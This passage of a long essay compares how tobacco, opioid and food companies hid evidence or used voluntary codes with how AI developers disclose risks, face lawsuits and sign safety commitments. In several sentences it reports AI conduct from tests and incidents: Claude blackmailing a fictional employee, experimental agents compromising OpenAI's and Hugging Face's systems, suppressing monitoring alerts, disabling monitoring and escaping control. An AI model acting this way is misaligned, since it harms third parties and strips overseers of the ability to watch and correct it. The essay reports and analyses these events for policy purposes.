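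Contracts had kept some of the industry's scientists quiet for years. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a psychologist at Philip Morris, showed that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine. The company made him withdraw a paper on the work and closed his laboratory in 1984. He could not speak about it publicly until 1994, when Philip Morris released him from his confidentiality agreement at Waxman's request. Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former head of research, had signed a similar agreement. CBS recorded an interview with him for *60 Minutes* in 1995, then held it back because its lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue the network for helping him break his contract. CBS broadcast the interview in February 1996, after the *Wall Street Journal* had published his testimony.

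The state lawsuits exposed far more documents than the whistleblowers had. Each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, and Minnesota's lawyers used it to obtain more than 30 million pages. Minnesota settled in May 1998, and the terms gave the public access to the papers in a Minneapolis warehouse. The settlement with 46 other states that November required the companies to post documents online. The university's archive now holds more than 14 million documents, which anyone can search.

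### The 2006 fraud ruling

The federal government built its own case largely on these papers. It sued the biggest companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law written to fight organised crime. Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, heard the case over nine months without a jury. In August 2006 she issued a 1,683-page opinion, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* quotes her conclusion that for 50 years the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" about the harm smoking does.

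Much of Kessler's opinion compares the companies' private papers with their public statements. In 1972 Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, described the industry as a specialised "segment of the pharmaceutical industry", because its products delivered "a potent drug". In 1994 the executives denied blending tobaccos to addict anyone. Kessler found that the companies had falsely denied that they controlled nicotine levels to create and sustain addiction, according to Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), a compilation of quotations from her opinion.

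The companies did the same with "light" cigarettes. In 1975 researchers at Philip Morris found that people smoking Marlboro Lights took bigger puffs and got about as much smoke as from ordinary Marlboros. The company kept selling Lights as a lower-tar choice. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* quotes Kessler's finding that the companies had marketed such brands as less harmful "in order to keep people smoking and sustain corporate revenues". The companies had also denied marketing to the young, but a 1984 report at R.J. Reynolds called younger adults the only source of "replacement smokers", a phrase Kessler used in her ruling.

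Some evidence was lost before trial. According to the US Department of Justice's summary of the case, the court ordered Philip Morris to pay $2.75 million in 2004 after finding that eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" had failed to preserve emails.

The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that Kessler found "overwhelming evidence" for most of the government's allegations, but no proof that the companies had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes. She also cleared Liggett, the smallest of the cigarette makers. Liggett had broken with the others in 1997 by admitting that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and had given the states internal papers. She rejected Philip Morris's argument that its website ruled out further fraud. The ruling gives some support to Amodei's advice to his industry, since Liggett, which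 confessed early and opened its files, did better in court than Philip Morris.

The ruling cost the companies little money. An appeals court had decided in the middle of the trial that the government could not take back past profits, which it had put at $280 billion, so Kessler could only order steps to prevent future fraud. She told the companies to stop using words such as "light", to close several research and trade bodies, and to keep their litigation documents public for another 15 years, a term recorded in Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al.*

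She also ordered the companies to publish "corrective statements" about the harm of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine and the false "light" label. The companies repeatedly appealed the wording. An appeals court removed an admission that they had deliberately deceived the public in 2015, and the phrase "Here is the truth" in 2017. The statements appeared in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, according to *10 appalling tobacco facts*, a summary of the case. About 200,000 shops then had to display them from October 2023 until June 2025, almost nineteen years after the ruling. By then about 11 per cent of American adults smoked, roughly half the share in 2006.

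### What Purdue admitted

Purdue's first guilty plea came in May 2007, when an affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, admitted that some supervisors and employees had marketed OxyContin to doctors as less addictive and less likely to be abused than other painkillers, "with the intent to defraud or mislead". Three executives pleaded guilty to a lesser charge that did not require prosecutors to prove they knew about the misleading marketing. The company and the executives paid about $635 million in total.

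Because there was no trial, much of the evidence stayed private. In 2018 the *New York Times* published details of a confidential 2006 memo in which federal prosecutors recommended felony charges against Purdue executives. The prosecutors believed the company had known of significant abuse of OxyContin soon after it went on sale in 1996. Purdue had said it learned of the problem only in 2000.

In November 2020 Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to three felonies. It admitted paying doctors through a speaking programme, and a medical records company for software prompts, to encourage prescriptions. It also admitted assuring the Drug Enforcement Administration that it had an effective programme to keep opioids out of illegal hands, while it continued marketing to more than 100 prescribers it had good reason to suspect. By 2020 OxyContin was widely known to be addictive, and this deception was about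 Purdue's safeguards. That makes it more like the accusations against AI developers than anything the tobacco companies said in 1954.

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Its first settlement would have protected the Sacklers from civil lawsuits, even by people who had not agreed to it, and the Supreme Court struck it down in June 2024. The ruling still occupied bankruptcy judges in September 2026, according to Law360's *Purdue, Ch. 15 Top Of Judges' Minds At ABI Event*. Under the replacement settlement, which a court approved in November 2025, the family gives up the company and pays up to $7 billion over 15 years. People who reject the deal can still sue. The settlement also provides for the release of more than 30 million documents. A new company, Knoa Pharma, takes over Purdue's business for public benefit. It named Michael Goettler chief executive in July 2026 (Knoa Pharma, 2026). The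 Sacklers have denied wrongdoing, and no prosecutor has charged any of them with a crime over OxyContin.

### What AI developers publish

A comparable gap at an AI developer would be a test result, incident log or internal forecast that contradicts what the company has told customers, investors or regulators. Outsiders have found few clear examples, partly because AI developers publish the kind of results that cigarette companies kept secret. They usually release a new model with a "system card", a report on how it performed in tests for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. People know about Claude's blackmail of a fictional employee because Anthropic reported it. In November 2026 Anthropic also told prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

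OpenAI has published damaging material too. In a report on 26 August 2026, it acknowledged that experimental models had compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, and it also commissioned and published an independent report. In October it disclosed that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. California cited the last two disclosures against the company, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

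An AI developer decides which tests to run, which results to release and how to describe them. It also cannot disclose what it has not noticed, and OpenAI says it did not notice the Hugging Face attack at first. Cigarette companies understood their product better than the public did. AI developers may know less about their products than cigarette companies knew about theirs, so a developer that says "we didn't know" could be telling the truth and still be admitting to poor monitoring.

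### What staff have disclosed

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract promising never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, estimated that the shares he was risking made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known of the threat to people's shares, but Piper then reported that his signature was on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI released former staff from the promise within days.

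The terms resemble the agreements that bound DeNoble and Wigand, although nobody has shown that OpenAI used them to hide a particular danger. Two weeks later, a group of current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn*, which asked companies to give up such agreements. They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

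When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He had led a team working on the control of very advanced AI, and had given OpenAI's board a similar warning by email, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). OpenAI had promised his team 20 per cent of its computing power, but according to the complaint the team got only 1 or 2 per cent, mostly on old machines. The evidence for this shortfall is a *New Yorker* investigation that relied on interviews, and no court has tested it.

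In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly." Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

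Two current Anthropic employees then backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. He thought it more than 10 per cent likely that AI would wipe out humanity in the coming ten years, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who heads another safety team, said that concern rose with seniority, but stressed that he was speaking for himself.

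Yeaman gave his judgement of nicotine in a confidential memo that became public 31 years later, after someone smuggled it out. Hubinger, by contrast, posted his view of AI under his own name and kept his job, at least at first. Coxon's resignation revealed little about the danger that Amodei had not already said on television. It was more useful as evidence of motive, because Coxon and Marks both said that companies keep building for fear of competitors, and Marks also cited commercial pressure. Neither Coxon nor Marks produced a document showing that a developer had privately established a danger and publicly denied it.

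### What the lawsuits allege

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that they promoted ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous, especially to children. He says OpenAI assured parents that the product was suitable for teenagers, although the free version did not check users' ages. He also alleges that in early 2024 OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o, the model behind several of the deaths in the complaint, to beat a Google release by a day. He says that safety testing that needed months took one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. OpenAI's preparedness team later conceded that the testing had been "squeezed".

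Uthmeier relies mostly on public sources as proof of what OpenAI knew. He quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and he treats as an admission OpenAI's statement in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that the model might give "advice on committing crimes". OpenAI made that statement while describing its efforts to train the model not to do this. Other passages come from newspaper reports and from testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, including the diary of its president, Greg Brockman. Private documents like the diary badly damaged the tobacco companies, but the extracts from it are about money and OpenAI's non-profit status, not ChatGPT's effect on users.

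California's case, filed on 16 November, is closer to the tobacco pattern. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant watch. He alleges that it actually broke its own policies and, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

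This is the most specific claim yet that an AI developer knew more than it told, but the 80 incidents may range from trivial to serious. Bonta says OpenAI refused to describe them fully and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Keeping quiet about an incident is different from lying about it, so he will have to show that OpenAI's assurances misled people. California's consumer law makes this easier than it was for the government in the tobacco case, because he does not need to prove that the company meant to deceive. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and that the state had singled it out over a challenge every major developer faces.

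ChatGPT keeps a written record of each conversation, which gives injured users and their families evidence that smokers lacked. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT about suicide, quote those exchanges in their lawsuit. They allege that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes another case, in which a woman alleges that OpenAI knew the man stalking her was dangerous.

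OpenAI has confirmed that in 2025 it banned the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, months before she carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company had considered telling the police but decided that her messages did not meet its threshold for doing so. An AI developer may have a warning about a named person, which raises a question about its duty to act that the tobacco cases never had to settle. Cigarette companies knew that their product would kill some smokers, but not which ones.

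By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. No court has yet decided whether Florida's and California's allegations are true, and a settlement such as Character.AI's neither proves nor disproves the claims it resolves. These complaints are therefore weaker evidence than Kessler's findings or Purdue's admissions.

### The social media verdicts

The nearest recent precedent is a pair of verdicts against social media companies in March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their apps had hooked her as a child. Senator Ed Markey said that Big Tech's "Big Tobacco moment" had arrived, according to Stan. Both companies said they would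 appeal.

Internal papers mattered here too. In one message that came out through the wider litigation, a Meta researcher wrote that Instagram "is a drug". New Mexico won under a consumer protection law much like the ones Florida and California are using against OpenAI, which shows that a state can win such a case over software without proving a racketeering conspiracy. But Meta had mostly defended its products as safe for teenagers, whereas a jury considering OpenAI will hear that OpenAI's chief executive signed a statement on human extinction.

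### When a warning becomes evidence

A public warning can help a company accused of fraud, but it can hurt one accused of negligence or of creating a public nuisance, because it suggests the company could foresee the harm and should have taken more care. Bonta makes this argument when he calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

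He also argues that OpenAI was open about the danger through ten years of warnings but misled the public about its precautions. Purdue similarly misled the Drug Enforcement Administration about a programme that was not working. Amodei's contrast with the cigarette companies covers only statements about danger, so a developer can pass his test and still mislead the public about its precautions.

The non-profit groups that sued five developers in November accept the companies' warnings as accurate and ask the court to stop the companies on that basis. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they write in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They quote Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors about insurance. Plaintiffs could not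 have argued this way against the tobacco industry in 1954, because the companies had conceded nothing.

If such arguments succeed, company lawyers will have a reason to advise silence, or to advise against running tests that might produce alarming results. Wells was addressing the same problem when he proposed clearing the "deadwood" from Brown & Williamson's files. Liggett's experience suggests that a company can benefit from disclosure, but Liggett admitted to harm that had already been proved, and it was small enough to gain from breaking with the other tobacco companies. An AI developer that publishes an alarming result today cannot know whether a court will credit it for honesty or treat the result as evidence that it knew of the danger.

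Nobody outside the AI companies can yet check how well their published results match their private ones. The tobacco archives allow that comparison for almost every year since 1953. The public evidence on AI consists of system cards, a few resignations, extracts from one executive's diary and a disputed count of incidents. Discovery in the Florida and California cases could add a great deal to this evidence, unless OpenAI settles on terms that keep the documents confidential.

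## Voluntary codes offered in place of law

Companies that expect a new law often offer a voluntary code instead, which can take effect sooner. AI developers have signed several such codes since 2023, but there has been little time to see their effects. The American food industry has had a voluntary code for advertising to children since 2006. Researchers outside the companies have recorded the advertisements and graded the food in them, so there is good evidence of what the code changed.

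### The food industry's pledge

In its 2006 review of food advertising, the Institute of Medicine advised Congress to legislate if companies failed to shift their advertising to children towards healthier products (Kunkel, McKinley and Wright, *The Impact of Industry Self-Regulation on the Nutritional Quality of Foods Advertised*, 2009). Also in 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, and the federal health department urged companies to adopt minimum nutritional standards.

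Ten companies responded within months by creating the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative. The Council of Better Business Bureaus, which businesses fund, ran it. By 2011 it had 17 members, including Coca-Cola, Kellogg, Kraft, McDonald's and PepsiCo. The Federal Trade Commission (2011) told Congress that together they accounted for 75 per cent of food advertising to children.

Most members promised to advertise only "better-for-you" products to children under 12. Coca-Cola, Hershey, Mars and Cadbury Adams promised not to advertise to them at all, as MediaPost's *Sara Lee Joins Children's Advertising Initiative* reported. Members also agreed to stop advertising food in elementary schools and to use licensed cartoon characters less. The Council would monitor them and refer offenders to the FTC, according to Supermarket News.

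Each company wrote its own definition of "better-for-you". PepsiCo's allowed it to advertise Baked Cheetos and Gatorade, a sweetened sports drink. FoodNavigator's *Food firms restrict advertising to kids* (2007) reported that cereal makers could advertise cereals with up to 12 grams of sugar per serving. The paper *Protecting Children From Harmful Food Marketing* reported that some definitions included toaster pastries and drinks containing 10 per cent fruit juice. The companies also decided that packaging, shop displays and advertisements during prime-time programmes popular with children did not count as advertising to children.

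### The guidelines Congress stalled

In 2009 Congress asked the FTC, the Food and Drug Administration, the CDC and the Department of Agriculture to recommend common standards for food marketed to anyone 17 or younger. Senators Tom Harkin, a Democrat, and Sam Brownback, a Republican, had proposed the idea. The four agencies published a draft in April 2011. Companies would have faced no penalty for ignoring it.

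The draft was much stricter than the companies' own rules. By 2016, food marketed to children was to make "a meaningful contribution to a healthful diet" (quoted in Roehr, *US efforts to limit marketing of unhealthy food to children are delayed*, 2012). The draft also limited saturated fat, salt and added sugar. For foods eaten in small portions, the sugar limit was 13 grams per 50 grams. A 30-gram serving of cereal could therefore contain about 8 grams of added sugar, a third less than the cereal makers allowed themselves.

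Companies said the guidelines would end the marketing of 88 of the 100 most popular food products, including Cheerios. Duff Wilson and Janet Roberts described the companies' campaign against the guidelines in a 2012 Reuters investigation, which The Fiscal Times reprinted. Food and media companies, including PepsiCo, Kellogg and Viacom, formed a coalition and paid for a study that predicted the loss of 75,000 jobs. Three marketing professors who reviewed the study called its findings false, but about 200 members of Congress signed letters citing it. In July 2011 the heads of Nestlé USA, Kellogg and General Mills went to the White House. According to two people who attended, the executives opposed government action and favoured voluntary initiatives.

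The guidelines were voluntary, and Harkin asked what the industry was so afraid of. Jo Ann Emerson, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funded the FTC, said the guidelines would inevitably become mandatory. She may have been right to worry, because a federal definition of unhealthy food would have given legislators a ready-made standard. It would also have let anyone see how far the companies' own definitions fell short. The companies also had a constitutional argument, since the First Amendment protects advertising, and the FTC acknowledged that some regulation could raise that problem.

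By October the agencies were scaling back their proposal. The FTC told Congress that its staff no longer wanted to cover most marketing to teenagers or to ask companies to remove cartoon mascots from packaging. It described the revised scope as "substantially similar" to the one most companies in the industry's own code already used. In December Emerson still added a 55-word sentence to a budget bill. As May explains in *Congress Restricts Funds for FTC Report on Food Marketing to Children* (2011), the sentence barred the FTC from spending money to complete the report unless the agencies complied with an executive order on regulation. The order required a cost-benefit analysis, which the agencies said was unprecedented for a voluntary guideline and too expensive. In March 2012 the FTC's chairman told Congress, "It's probably time to move on."

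Reuters found that more than 50 food and drink groups that opposed the guidelines had spent over $175 million on lobbying since 2009, compared with $83 million in the previous three years. These totals cover everything the groups lobbied on, including soda taxes, so it is unknown how much they spent to defeat the guidelines.

The industry had offered its own code as a reason not to legislate, then fought a voluntary standard because the government had written it. But while the agencies were taking comments on the draft, the pressure led the code's members to agree for the first time on uniform nutrition criteria, to take effect by 2014. The FTC called these considerably stronger than the old pledges. Cooper, a journalist at the trade publication Just Food, credited the agreement to the prospect of government intervention.

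### What the code changed

Kunkel, McKinley and Wright recorded 139 children's programmes on seven American networks for a 2009 study commissioned by the advocacy group Children Now. They graded the advertised foods on a government scale of "Go", "Slow" and "Whoa", the last for foods to eat only on special occasions. "Whoa" products made up 84 per cent of food advertisements in 2005, before the code, and 72.5 per cent in 2009. Fewer than one in a hundred advertisements were for a "Go" food, such as fruit or vegetables.

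Even this modest improvement did not last. Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer (2015), in *Evaluating Industry Self-Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, compared 625 food advertisements from 2007 with 354 from 2013 and found no significant change in nutritional quality. In 2013 the "Whoa" share was 80.5 per cent, about one point higher than in 2007. Companies outside the code were partly responsible, but 75 per cent of the members' own advertisements were also for "Whoa" products. The members had written such undemanding pledges that they could still comply fully, and WGBH's *Promises, Promises* (2015) quotes the researchers' finding of "complete conformity with company pledges".

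A three-step scale can miss smaller improvements, such as when a cereal maker cuts sugar but its product stays in the lowest grade. The code's director said that members had changed or created more than 100 products to reduce salt, fat, sugar or calories. The results also look better after the uniform criteria took effect. Powell, Leider and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Children’s Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television*, used audience data from about 41,000 households and judged products by the nutrient limits in the abandoned federal guidelines. On children's programmes, the share of members' food and drink advertisements that were for unhealthy products fell from more than 90 per cent in 2013 to about 51 per cent in 2022.

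The number of food advertisements that children aged 2 to 5 saw on television also fell by 78 per cent, from 4,611 a year to 1,035. Much of the fall was probably due to children watching less television and spending more time on other screens. By 2022 more than 90 per cent of the food advertisements they saw on television came during programmes that the researchers did not class as children's programmes, and the code's main promise did not apply to those advertisements.

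The companies also chose which of their approved products to promote. *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children* (Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris, 2023) scored the approved foods from 0 to 100 for nutrition after the code's nutrition criteria became stricter again in 2020. The median was 47 for foods that companies advertised on children's channels and 72 for those they did not. British rules ban advertising to children for foods that score 62 or lower. BBB National Programs, which now runs the code, still presents it as a way for industry to address lawmakers' concerns.

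### England's Responsibility Deal

In 2011 the British government tried voluntary pledges on a larger scale. Under the Public Health Responsibility Deal, companies and other organisations in England chose which pledges to make on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* quotes the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, as saying that partnership could achieve "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". Sixteen of the 21 members of the group overseeing the deal represented major industries. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, refused to sign the alcohol section, citing weak policies and conflicts of interest.

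A team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine evaluated the deal. *Getting England to be more physically active* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015), one of the team's studies, reviewed the evidence that the promised measures work, then used the signatories' published plans to judge whether the deal had prompted those measures. In a companion study of the alcohol pledges, the team judged that about two thirds of the measures were already under way or would have happened anyway, and could clearly attribute only about one in ten to the deal. These proportions are rough because the judgements relied on the companies' own paperwork, which often lacked detail. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, a later analysis of why the deal had so little effect, reported that signatories also tended to choose pledges to inform customers over stronger measures such as limits on marketing.

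Before the Responsibility Deal, Britain had run a more demanding voluntary scheme to cut salt in food. From 2003 the Food Standards Agency, a government body, pressed manufacturers to use less salt. It set targets for dozens of types of food and published companies' progress, while ministers kept open the option of legislating. Salt consumption fell by about 15 per cent in a decade. The Responsibility Deal then took over the programme. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"* reports that the Deal had 776 partners by June 2015, but only 78 had joined its 2012 salt pledge, and several large companies had not. In 2019 Laverty and colleagues estimated that the yearly fall in salt consumption had slowed by almost half after 2011. Other things changed in those years too, and further cuts may have been harder to make, but companies did more under a voluntary scheme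 when a public body set the targets and kept checking on them.

### The calorie pledge

The best case for a voluntary code is a pledge that 16 American food manufacturers made in May 2010 through their Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation. They promised to sell a trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007, and 1.5 trillion fewer by 2015, according to *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*. The pledge had numerical targets and deadlines, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, paid researchers at the University of North Carolina to check whether the companies met them.

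Ng, Slining and Popkin published the result in 2014, after matching sales records from shop scanners with the products' nutrition labels. By 2012 the companies were selling 6.4 trillion fewer calories than in 2007, a fall of more than 10 per cent and over four times the 2015 target. This was 78 fewer calories per American per day, compared with a fall of only about 11 for other national brands.

The dispute is over how much of this was due to the pledge. The companies measured from 2007, so they could count three years of falling sales from before the pledge. Those years included a recession, and Americans were already buying fewer calories in packaged food. In a second paper, Ng and Popkin examined purchases by households with children and allowed for earlier trends and the state of the economy. Calories from the companies' products had fallen less since the pledge than those trends predicted,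 so although the companies kept their promise, they may not have changed their plans to do it.

### What Chile did by law

Chile's 2016 rules left much less to companies' discretion. The government set limits for sugar, salt, saturated fat and calories. Products that exceeded a limit had to carry black warning labels, and companies could no longer advertise them to children under 14, sell them in schools or put cartoon characters on the packets. In 2018 Chile also banned television advertisements for these products from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. The ban covered programmes children watch with adults, which American companies had left out of their own restrictions. Health authorities could fine companies that broke the rules.

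In 2023 Dillman Carpentier and colleagues reported that Chilean children's exposure to television advertisements for these foods had fallen by 73 per cent. The American fall was similar, at 78 per cent, but took nine years instead of about three. Chile's figure counts only unhealthy products. In the United States, more than two thirds of the food and drink advertisements that children still saw in 2022 were for unhealthy products. There is much less evidence that Chile's law reduced obesity.

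### What makes a code work

Companies can be held to a promise with a measurable target, but the calorie pledge shows that they can choose a target they were likely to reach anyway. Outside checks can reveal that a promise is weak, but they don't strengthen it. Kunkel's team found full compliance even though most of the food advertised was unhealthy. The American code had almost no penalties. The Council could refer an offender to the FTC, which had no authority to regulate food marketing to children but could have pursued a company for deceiving the public about a promise.

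The threat of law probably mattered most. American companies created their code after the Institute of Medicine had raised the prospect of legislation, and they agreed on common criteria while the federal guidelines were pending. After Congress removed that threat, they did not tighten the criteria again until 2020. Companies can also make threats, as in 2018, when soda makers used a proposed ballot measure to pressure California into banning new local soda taxes.

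### AI developers' promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their models from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. They said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

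Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple scored 13.

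Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, with an average of 17 per cent. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security and kept quiet about it, since describing defences can help attackers, and the commitments did not require them to publish most of this information. A zero therefore means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise.

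Some of the high scores are also generous. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, often because they made no models that produced either. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. The researchers sometimes struggled to decide what a promise meant. One commitment, to "empowering trust and safety teams", did not specify how much power or money would be enough. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers.

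Food researchers could check compliance more easily, because anyone can record a television advertisement and read a nutrition label, while a model's security and much of its testing are handled inside the company. An average score also means less when one failure could be catastrophic. Keeping 25 of 30 promises is a good result by the standards of the food code, but one of the five questions OpenAI failed was whether it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

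### Safety frameworks that companies can rewrite

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, including the level at which a risk would become intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model. This came closer to a measurable limit than anything in the White House commitments, but each company would set its own limit, much as food companies had written their own definitions of "better-for-you".

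The companies had until February 2025 to publish, and several missed the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI produced a draft, then missed its own deadline for finishing it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

Later that year Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best practice from each of the others would have scored only 52 per cent. Most frameworks did not state in numbers how much risk the company would accept, or what model abilities would make it stop development. The researchers judged documents, so a company could do better or worse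 in practice than its score suggests.

Several companies have also loosened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change. In May, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protecting the model against the company's most sophisticated insiders.

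Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a unilateral promise from its original 2023 policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It undertook instead to publish regular reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. This may be true, but Anthropic already faced that competition when it made the promise, and a commitment to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company.

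Although some revisions have weakened the codes, Google DeepMind extended its framework in September 2025 to cover models that manipulate people or resist human control. The companies can also fairly say that nobody knows exactly where the limits should be, whereas nutritionists had decades of research to draw on. The frameworks gave the companies and their critics something to test. California and the European Union have since based legal duties on them, so the AI codes have already led to more law than the American food code has.

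A public promise may also carry more legal risk than it appears to. If California wins its case over OpenAI's testing policies, courts could penalise other companies for breaking voluntary promises, and those companies would then have good reason to keep their promises vague.

### The Paris Call

The latest international code is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron announced on 9 November 2026. Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The list stayed open, and a version published the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

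Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut the models down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is fairly concrete, and the Hugging Face break-in four months earlier had shown why it was needed. The promise on independent evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already allows little outside testing could sign without changing anything.

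The signatories also commit to complying strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, with independent evaluation. This commitment could become demanding if governments set demanding standards. For now the signatories have no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The declaration contains no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

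Google, Meta and China did not sign. Neither did the United States, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had ruled out a pause in September, took part in the discussions. The American government has more power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft than all the governments that signed, so without it, the threat of law must come mainly from American states and the European Union.

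## Supporting a law on the industry's own terms

A company that cannot stop a law may do better by helping to write it. Philip Morris sued in the 1990s to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating cigarettes, then spent most of the next decade asking Congress to give the agency that power. Congress did so in 2009, over the objections of the company's main rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for binding law too, and a leak in October 2026 showed the terms Anthropic had been proposing to Congress.

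### Philip Morris and the 2009 Tobacco Control Act

The lawsuit challenged the FDA's claim that it could regulate cigarettes as drug-delivery devices. In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had never given the agency that power. Philip Morris had won, but that same year it began pressing Congress to give the FDA authority over cigarettes.

Landman, writing for PR Watch, quotes a 1998 memo in which Mark Berlind, one of the company's lawyers, recommended regulation as a way to "perpetuate the existing framework's philosophy that adults continue to be permitted to assume" the risks of smoking. A legal paper from the same year described an arrangement in which the government would make sure that manufacturers added no extra risk and would keep smokers informed of the risk that remained. In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) interpret this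 as a plan to move liability away from the companies, since informing customers would become the government's job.

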